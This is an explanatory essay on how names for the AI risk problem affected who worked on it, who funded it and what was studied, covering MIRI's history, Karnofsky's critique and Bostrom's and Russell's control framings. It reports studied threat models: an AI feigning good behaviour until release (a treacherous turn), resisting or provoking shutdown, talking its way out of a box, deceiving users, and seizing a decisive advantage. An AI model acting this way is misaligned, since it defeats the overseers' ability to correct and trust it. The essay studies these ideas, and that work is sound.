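# How names for the AI risk problem shaped who worked on it, who paid and what was studied

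## What a name can change, and how to tell whether it did

Since about 2000, people who fear harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have called their problem Friendly AI, the control problem, alignment, AI safety and AI security. The names have changed more than the fear, which is that capable AI systems may cause very large harm through their own behaviour, through people who misuse them, or through the competition they provoke between companies and between states. The researchers, donors and topics of study have also changed a great deal over the same years. It is hard to establish whether the names contributed to those changes, because new names tended to appear at the same time as new money, new governments and better models.

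*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to systems that operate outside anyone's control. The report uses "systemic risks" for those that follow from wide deployment, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking. It treats competition as a pressure on developers to put speed before risk management. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats competition as a source of catastrophe in its own right, since a military or corporate race could rush people into handing decisions to machines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to build AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, adds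 that this could happen even if every system did what its user intended, because competitors who each rely on AI a little more than before may together give up control.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces organised work on the problem to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute aimed for a Friendly AI, one whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced a wide public to the control problem, and that year a research agenda from Yudkowsky's institute brought "alignment" into use. "AI safety" spread among machine learning researchers from 2015 and among governments from 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.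 The newer terms did not replace the older ones on these dates, and researchers still use "alignment" and "safety" every day.

Much of the early work came from people concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of them also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes these overlapping groups as one community, whose members stay connected through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community has also had a large donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021, according to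 *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one analyst's table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026.

AI ethics is a separate research field from AI safety and focuses on fairness, accountability and the present harms of deployed systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that both fields formed in the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use, and that ethics researchers focus on the experience of affected communities. Relations between the two fields have often been poor. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a complaint from each side. Critics of AI safety object that attention to improbable catastrophes draws talent and money away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Critics of AI ethics respond that calls for justice or inclusion often lack the detail engineers need to build a model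 differently.

### Framing

The theory of how wording affects judgement comes largely from the study of political communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy, and sometimes all four. In his example, American reporters covering foreign affairs during the cold war picked out civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors and commended American support for the other side. Entman held that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

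Entman illustrated the point with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as certain to leave 400 dead, 22% did. This result applies only partly to names for a research field. The two descriptions of the programme meant the same thing, but "safety" and "security" differ in meaning, so a person who reacts differently to them may be reacting to a different proposal. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs to what they read.

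A single term can hold a frame. Entman, using an example from the sociologist William Gamson, argued that once most people accept a term such as "affirmative action", a speaker who uses another one risks losing credibility or even the audience. This makes an established name hard to study, since people will use it whether or not they share the view behind it.

Sociologists have a similar scheme for social movements. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide framing into diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why anyone should join in). The diagnosis tends to limit which remedies look reasonable. Calling the AI problem one of security suggests that an attacker is to blame and that the remedy is stronger defenses, while calling it one of alignment suggests that the fault lies in the system's own goals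 and that the remedy is to change how developers train it.

People who agree that a danger exists can still disagree about its cause. Benford found that peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s shared a fear of nuclear war but fought over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. He also found that activists who stressed the threat's severity and urgency came to feel less able to do anything about it. They made up for this by appealing to duty.

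### Three routes from a name to a field

A name can affect who joins a field, because people usually hear it before they read any of the work and guess from it whether the work is for them. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying "AI safety" to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field covers, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the existential claims. Their evidence is a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, which found much work on practical problems of current systems, such as noisy data and deliberate attacks. The review supports their view that the field is wider than its reputation, but it doesn't show that anyone stayed away, because it covers only people who published.

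Widening the frame can also lead to disputes within a movement. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied two West German protest campaigns, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups if the problems plausibly connect. Benford and Snow discuss this proposal alongside several case studies in which movements extended their frames to win new supporters and then began quarrelling about purity, efficiency and turf.

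A name can also affect funding, because funders write down what they will pay for, and a project whose name matches that description has an easier time at the first reading. But funding can also influence the choice of name. Benford and Snow cite Valocchi's study of the American civil rights movement, which settled on a frame of rights and integration after internal battles. Valocchi found that the outcome depended on who controlled important sources of funding and which organisations political elites favoured or repressed, rather than on cultural appeal.

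The amount of research on a topic also doesn't always track its grant funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, drew about 37 times as much research attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The ratio is rough because it relies on what one person could document, and because grant totals leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

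The last way a name can have an effect is by changing the research agenda, the set of subproblems that a field treats as central and funds. The name's dictionary meaning does not determine that set. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that one simple and appealing view of the field is in tension with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk. On that view, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so a study of biased hiring software would count.

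Researchers can partly measure how far the agendas have separated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 from safety researchers and laboratories. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm and the safety papers more with risks anticipated from AI capabilities, though concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. The researchers had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and put 95.4% of the papers in a category called disengagement. That figure includes plenty of ordinary specialisation, because a paper that never mentions the other field scores lowest on engagement.

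Roytburg and Miller instead looked at co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps. Because they assigned papers to camps by keyword, they established that people who share a vocabulary also tend to share co-authors, but not whether the vocabulary or the collaboration came first.

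### Telling the effect of a name from other causes

Three checks help show whether a name made a difference. The first is whether people, money or research topics shifted before or after the name changed. The second is whether participants said the name mattered to them, preferably in documents from the time. The third is whether anything else changed when the name did.

Checking dates can weaken a plausible explanation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* links a surge in grants for AI governance, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, to the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. But by its own yearly figures, grants had already nearly tripled, from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to have had much effect on that year's grants. Testimony can also mislead, because people who chose a name have a motive to say that it worked, and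 people whom it put off seldom leave a record.

The topics covered by a name can also change while the name stays the same. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept "safety" in the title. With reward modelling, which means training a model to predict which outputs people prefer, the name changed instead. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records no event for it after 2017, but the research continued through 2025 as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who counts papers by keyword can mistake such a change of name for one topic ending and another beginning.

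Several causes other than the name come up repeatedly. The most pervasive is better models. Burden credits both Bostrom's book and the deep learning revolution, the rapid progress with large neural networks from 2012 onward, with rallying talent and funding to the problem. Because the two overlapped, the growth of those years cannot be attributed to Bostrom's vocabulary alone. Incidents are another cause, since reports that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks give security specialists a reason to take an interest, whatever the programme is called. Elections also bring in ministers and officials with their own priorities, and the US AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name in 2025, the first year of a new administration.

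A single donor can shift total funding for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of the 2017 total was one grant to OpenAI. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million in 2022. The fund stopped giving that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Neither change had anything to do with what people called the field.

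An invented example shows how the checks combine. A foundation renames its AI Safety Fund the AI Security Fund and keeps the same budget, staff and rules. Within a year, the share of applicants from computer security rises from 10% to 30%, several new applicants write on their forms that they thought the old name excluded them, and proposals about unintended behaviour in AI systems become rarer. All of this is evidence that the new name had an effect. Now suppose that the share of security applicants at a similar fund, which kept the word "safety", rose from 10% to 25% over the same year. Some wider cause, perhaps a much-publicised attack, would then explain most of the first fund's rise, and the new name perhaps five of the 20 percentage points.

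The case for an effect would be weaker still if the rise had begun a year before the renaming, or if the usual applicants had resubmitted old proposals with "security" added to the titles. It would be weakest if the foundation had also hired a director from the defence ministry who brought new money, rewrote the rules and then chose a name to match. Applicants would then be responding to the money and the rules, and the name would have had little effect beyond publicising them.

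## Friendly AI: a small institute and its donors, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute wanted a Friendly AI to keep its benevolent goals even as it rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky, who held no university post, first presented the idea to a sympathetic audience, a mailing list of Extropians, who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life. *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft to the list in April 2001. He had planned a small subpaper, but eight months later it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and its early papers now carry that name.

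### What "Friendly" meant

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term "Friendly AI" to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. "Friendly" covered behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and did not require a copy of the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky expected these systems to improve far beyond human ability, perhaps very quickly. He therefore argued that a design that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false would fail in the long run. Designers also had to make the AI want the right things rather than count on restraining it by force.

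Someone then has to say what the right things are. In the 2001 design, as Burden describes it, the AI's main goal was to become friendlier, and it would refine its idea of friendliness from experience. Yudkowsky (2004) gave a fuller answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starting from an example in which Fred wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

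He proposed that the AI work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak and muddled one among 60%, so agreement would not mean a majority vote. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would have to shut down or call a programmer.

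### The research agenda

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Designers had to keep a goal fixed in a system that modifies itself, choose something good for the system to do, and specify the goal so that pursuing it would not wipe out humanity. He thought the first was relatively straightforward in theory and called the last the hard part. An AI with a "reward button" for pleasing its users might fill the solar system with records of reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces.

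By 2011 that supposedly straightforward problem had become central. In an interview for the charity evaluator GiveWell, the institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011) that a main question was how to build something that keeps the same overall goal as it continues to modify its own code.

The difficulty is partly logical. Suppose an AI will replace itself with a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will serve its goal. The successor also acts on proofs, so the AI must first prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to prove that its own axioms are reliable, which includes proving that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The AI could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would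 be able to prove less than the one before.

The institute also studied decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, for a related reason. In standard theories, the agent is separate from the world it acts on. That assumption fits badly if the agent can copy its own code, or if others can read the code and predict its choices. Visiting fellows at the institute were revising one alternative, updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have done best to adopt before it learned anything about its situation.

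The machine learning of the time had little place in this agenda. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed ways to wipe out the human species. One was to find a few designs that work, without necessarily understanding why, and tack them together. That is close to the method of a researcher who trained statistical models on data and judged them by their test scores. Yudkowsky also wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI. Learning did appear in the theory, but mainly as a source of failures, as in the examples of the reward button and the smiling faces.

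Politics had little place either. *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) with a minus sign in its contents list, and selective support with a plus sign. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) complained that the institute discounted politics before the singularity, the expected moment when machines start to improve themselves beyond human understanding.

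The assumptions behind the name shaped these choices more than the name itself did. Anyone who expects a self-improving machine to become too powerful to restrain will want to study its goals first, whatever they call the work. MIRI kept much of the same agenda when it later started using the term "aligned AI".

### Who joined and who paid

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Practically A Book Review* says AI safety in the early 2000s was the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists". The early publicity fits this. *Creating Friendly AI* carried praise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and from Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, posted a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on his website.

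Later supporters came through Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning that grew around Yudkowsky's essays, and through the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In MIRI's fundraising appeal *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute said it had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and would now turn to research.

A few mathematically trained people had already joined. In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where participants looked for a way around the successor problem by letting a system assign probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI (2013) named four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. The institute was drawing its researchers and its money from the same small circle. Herreshoff and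 Bárász were also donors, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists each with a lifetime total of about $50,000.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the largest early donor. In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that they had raised roughly $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page show a higher total for 2010, so Thiel's share of donations was probably closer to a third than a half. The Thiel Foundation's gifts eventually reached $1,627,000.

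| Year | Contributions | Programme income | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

Thiel may have funded the institute for reasons other than Friendly AI. In a 2012 critique of the institute, Karnofsky wrote that he had found no public statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and he suspected from their talks at the Summit that both disagreed with them. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought the two men might support the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. If so, their support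 had much more to do with the name "Singularity" than with "Friendly".

According to the institute's staff, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas and gave money after finding none. But even he wanted a somewhat different agenda. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked for work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. *Creating Friendly AI* had advised designers not to count on such restraints.

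### Karnofsky's critique

Supporters of the institute repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. GiveWell (2010) had already said that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why at length on Less Wrong. His critique is a good test of the framing because he considered reducing existential risk a promising cause for philanthropy but still rejected the institute's way of posing the problem.

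Karnofsky first argued that a "Friendly" AI would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a team's formal argument for its design, he put the chance of disaster from switching the system on above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. The institute agreed that the task was very hard but replied that not attempting it would be worse.

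Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had assumed advanced AI would have to be an agent. He believed it could run as a tool instead, and that this would be much safer. A tool calculates which action would score best and shows the user the result, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent also carries out the action. The institute answered that showing the user the result is harder than it sounds, because someone still has to specify mathematically what counts as a good plan and an honest explanation. A system scored only on outcomes might tell its user something false to bring about an outcome that scores well. The institute also argued that even if the first six teams built tools, a seventh could build an agent.

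Karnofsky also thought that the institute was preparing for one unlikely future. He was over 90% confident that its distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He pointed out that programmers often judge how intelligent ordinary software is by whether it does what they want, so friendliness might come built in. The institute replied that it wanted to train specialists who could look at the mathematics of any proposed AI, not just one design, and see what it would do to the things people value.

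The rest of the critique was about competence. Karnofsky cited weak endorsements, few publications and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the budget was $541,080. He advised donors to withhold their money. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing.

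One of these weaknesses did follow from the framing. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky had suggested that the institute prove itself with useful products such as speech recognition. Staff were reluctant because their mission was to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, and publishing general knowledge about how to build AI could help those building the unfriendly kind. They therefore had a reason to hold back the results that would impress a funder.

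Donations rose by 51% in 2012 despite the critique, though they might have risen further without it. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky went on to lead, later became MIRI's largest donor, giving it $15.9 million.

### The word and the change of name

The name "Friendly" had two advantages. It set the standard that an AI should do good, not just be harmless, as an AI locked in a box might be. It also described a disposition, which is what matters most to people dealing with something much more powerful than they are. Its goodwill is more useful to them than a promise that it will follow instructions.

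But the word "Friendly" also invited the misunderstanding that Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent. Someone who had heard only the name might think of a cheerful robot or a children's story. *What is Friendly AI?* explained the word as "nice rather than hostile" and contrasted Friendly AI with the villains of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, while *Creating Friendly AI* had a long chapter on why AI minds would not resemble human ones.

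The term "Friendly AI" was also closely associated with Yudkowsky and his institute. In January 2013, Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* article credited him with the term, and an academic who used it risked appearing to accept his whole theory. Still, the same article quoted a discussion of his proposal from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, so the term had not kept the idea out of mainstream teaching.

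The institute changed its name for a commercial reason. It had sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It did consider recruitment when choosing the new name. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that researchers had said in market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow. This is direct testimony that a name can put people off, although the researchers were predicting their own reactions and MIRI was defending a choice it had already made. The testimony also concerned the name of an employer rather than the name of the problem. The term "Friendly AI" remained in use after the change. That October, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI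 (Open Philanthropy, 2013).

Judging by the dates, the new name explains little about the institute's ties to researchers or its donations. The workshop with participants from Berkeley and Google took place two months before the name changed. Contributions grew by 32% in 2013, more slowly than in 2012. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the new name, the turn to research and better relations with AI researchers to Muehlhauser's leadership, and also credits him with making the institute more professional.

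### Why most academics stayed away

The state of AI was probably the main reason. Friendly AI was a theory about machines that could plan in the real world and redesign themselves, and nobody had such a machine to experiment on. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Burden describes research before 2014 as largely theoretical, and says deep learning encouraged experiments by showing what advanced AI might look like.

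Outsider status also hurt Yudkowsky's institute, but a university affiliation would not have solved the problem. Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats from advanced AI, among other large questions. It had academic standing and a neutral name, yet the surge of talent and funding came only after his 2014 book, when deep learning was already advancing fast. Yudkowsky's institute was further held back because its publications were mostly in philosophy, and its manner may have lost it some goodwill. Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, had urged developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

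The evidence that the word "Friendly" did harm is weaker. The word may have embarrassed some researchers who would otherwise have taken an interest. But with a plainer name, academics would still have had no system to test, and Karnofsky would still have had the same three objections.

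## The control problem: philosophers and public figures from 2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom recast the problem of Friendly AI as one of control. He asked how the sponsor of a project to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field) could ensure that the finished system would pursue the sponsor's goals. Alan Turing had already raised this worry in 1951, when he told a radio audience that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Burden quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

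Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" because it had gathered techno-utopian connotations that were mostly irrelevant to his argument. But he kept many of the Singularity Institute's ideas. *Superintelligence* has a section on coherent extrapolated volition, and in the preface he warns that an "unfriendly" superintelligence would stop people from replacing it.

### A principal and a more capable agent

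Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf and cannot be sure that the agent will. Bostrom saw two such problems in building superintelligence. The first is between a project's sponsor and its scientists and programmers, who might not serve the sponsor's interests. He thought ordinary management methods, such as background checks and independent auditors, could deal with this, although a project in a close race might skimp on them. The second is between the developers and the system they are building. Bostrom mostly used "control problem" for this second problem, where the agent is more capable than its principal and the usual methods fail.

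A trial period is one method that fails. Developers of other technologies can test them in a laboratory, release them gradually and stop if trouble appears. A superintelligent system with bad goals might realise that behaving well would get it released, and do so until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. He also argued that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. Developers would therefore need a method of control before the system became superintelligent, and the method would have to work the first time.

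He sorted the candidates into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants.

| Class | Method | Idea | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the system to a narrow output channel | It may persuade someone to let it out |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation pay better than defection | Sanctions cannot restrain a system with a decisive lead |
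| Capability control | Stunting | Restrict its hardware or information | Too little fails, and too much makes it useless |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut it down at signs of danger | Impatient developers may simply restart it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down rules or values for it | Small errors can be catastrophic |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals | "Small impact" is hard to define |
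| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out good values | Someone must still specify the procedure |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Make a mind with acceptable motives more intelligent | The motives may change along the way |

For boxing, one of these methods, Bostrom suggested surrounding the computer with metal mesh, because even a system with no transmitter might produce radio waves by moving electrons around its own circuits. A person would still have to read the system's answers, and the system might manipulate that person. Complete isolation would remove the danger but make the system useless.

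One of Bostrom's incentive schemes uses secret strings of numbers as rewards. Developers would design the AI to value these tokens for their own sake. The first token would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the next 99% of what remained, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries a risk below 1% of losing the next token, that defecting carries a risk of at least 2%, and that losing a token ends the supply. The AI would then cooperate, because cooperating gives it an expected share of more than 98.01% (0.99 × 0.99) of the remaining satisfaction, while defecting gives it at most 98%. Bostrom pointed out that the scheme fails if the AI doubts that people will keep giving it tokens, or if people cannot tell whether its work has served their interests.

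He regarded confinement, stunting and tripwires as supplementary safeguards, so safety would depend mainly on motivation selection. But, like Yudkowsky, he thought that writing values down directly might be hopeless. An AI told to maximise pleasure, for example, might fill the universe with circuits that met a faulty definition of pleasure but felt nothing. He saw more promise in indirect normativity, which would leave much of the hard thinking about values to the superintelligence.

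### The questions it raised and the ones it left out

Shutting a machine down became a research problem of its own. Burden describes a result by Soares and colleagues about an AI that maximises a numerical score and has an off switch. The AI will resist being switched off if that scores too low, and will behave badly enough to make its overseers press the switch if it scores too high. If the designers set the score so that the AI is indifferent to being switched off, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

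Under this framing, AI that people already used got much less attention. Bostrom declined to predict when a breakthrough would come, and most of his book is about what would happen afterwards. It mentions pocket calculators and search engines as very limited examples of question-answering machines. He did discuss unemployment and races between rival projects, but no chapter or section covers biased decisions by deployed software or criminals' use of AI. Misuse also falls outside the control problem as he defined it, because a dictator whose superintelligence carried out his wishes would have solved that problem.

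Some of Bostrom's early readers noticed this gap. In *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book, a political scientist complained that other participants kept writing "we". The commenter argued that politics always includes "them" as well, since rogue states can hire engineers and security agencies within one country keep secrets from each other. On this view, a technical method of control would do little good unless rival governments and companies all used it.

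Bostrom also assumed that developers would have some choice about what kind of machine to build. One of his tripwires would monitor an AI's beliefs and plans to catch the moment it first thought of deceiving people. He noted that some neural networks might be too opaque for this and saw that as a possible reason to avoid them. Companies later built their most capable systems out of neural networks.

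### Who took it up

The best-known statement about control appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014, two months before the book. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of a Hollywood film to call for research on the risks of AI. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The short-term question of who controls AI covers the misuse that Bostrom's definition left out.

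The article said that little serious research was under way outside a few non-profit institutes, and it named four: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were not disinterested in recommending them, because all three sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted their membership when it publicised the article. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Hawking had cited its work, although the article only listed the institute's name.

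Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By October he was asking governments to regulate AI development. Burden also counts Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, among the book's admirers.

Bostrom's choice of name probably did not bring these men to the subject. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Musk and Russell for discussions while he was writing, along with Jaan Tallinn and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Musk had already invested in a company that was trying to build human-level AI, according to International Business Times' *Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. The book gave people who were already interested a common text to recommend, and publication by Oxford University Press gave it authority. Musk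 followed his recommendation with a donation in 2015.

Universities also gained from the attention. On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of the £10 million Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. In his speech, reproduced in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he warned that AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. He also recalled his 2014 call for research and said he was glad someone had listened.

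But the centre's research agenda was much wider than the control problem. Its first seven projects included work on autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, and trust and transparency. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research who sat on its advisory board, warned at the same event about the limitations of AI and the danger of using it uncritically, nearly the opposite of Hawking's fear. A frightening account of superintelligence had helped draw attention to the subject, but the resulting institution spent its money on a broad set of questions that scholars from many disciplines could study.

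### Russell's version: control through uncertainty

Russell mattered to the cause because he was a leading AI researcher and had co-written the field's standard textbook. *Prospect* magazine called him one of the most prominent voices within the discipline on developing AI safely. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but he located the fault in ordinary AI research rather than in a hypothetical future machine.

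In what Russell called the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People can rarely state their objectives completely, so a more capable machine may do more damage pursuing an incomplete one. The machine also has a reason to stop anyone from interfering, because interference would make it less likely to succeed. Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour.

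A robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants might keep people in control. For example, a robot might be considering an action that its owner would value at +50 with a probability of 60% and at −50 with a probability of 40%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, and switching itself off has a value of zero. If the robot proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will allow the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner decide. In general, if *U* is the action's unknown value to the owner, the expected value of max(*U*, 0) is never lower than either zero or the expected value of *U*.

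This avoids the dilemma that Soares and colleagues found, because nobody has to choose a score for being switched off. The robot accepts the switch because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks. But by the same arithmetic, a robot that is already sure the action is worth +50 gains nothing by waiting, so its reason to defer weakens as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified. The owner also has to be a reasonably good judge. In this example, if the owner decided wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot would do better to act without asking.

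Russell's version of the problem again covered existing products, and his main example was the software that selects posts on social media. A program rewarded for clicks may learn what its users like, but it may also learn to change them so that they click more predictably. Russell also acknowledged difficulties that Bostrom had kept in the background by framing the problem around a single sponsor. These included how a machine should act when the people it affects want different things, and how to stop it from changing their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

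### Arguments over the word

In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky objected that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. He wanted a name that made choosing the direction a normal part of building the rocket. His objection applies to some extent to Bostrom's four capability control methods, which assume that the system may work against its makers. It applies less to motivation selection, and even less to Russell's proposal. Russell compared his robot to an employee but noted that it would have no interests of its own.

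The word "control" can also suggest domination. In the *Superintelligence 13* discussion, one participant asked whether someone thinking about a partnership would think about how to control their partner. The comparison would matter a great deal if AI systems had interests that deserved respect, but it does not show that people should give up the ability to stop a powerful system whose goals they cannot check.

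Journalists used images from science fiction. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reported tweets that did not mention robots, and International Business Times told its readers that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". Supporters of the cause also used such images. Hawking and his co-authors opened their article with a reference to a film. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported Musk as saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. The name "Friendly AI" had also been associated with science fiction. The word "control" probably made the association easier, but people would have made it anyway because of the subject.

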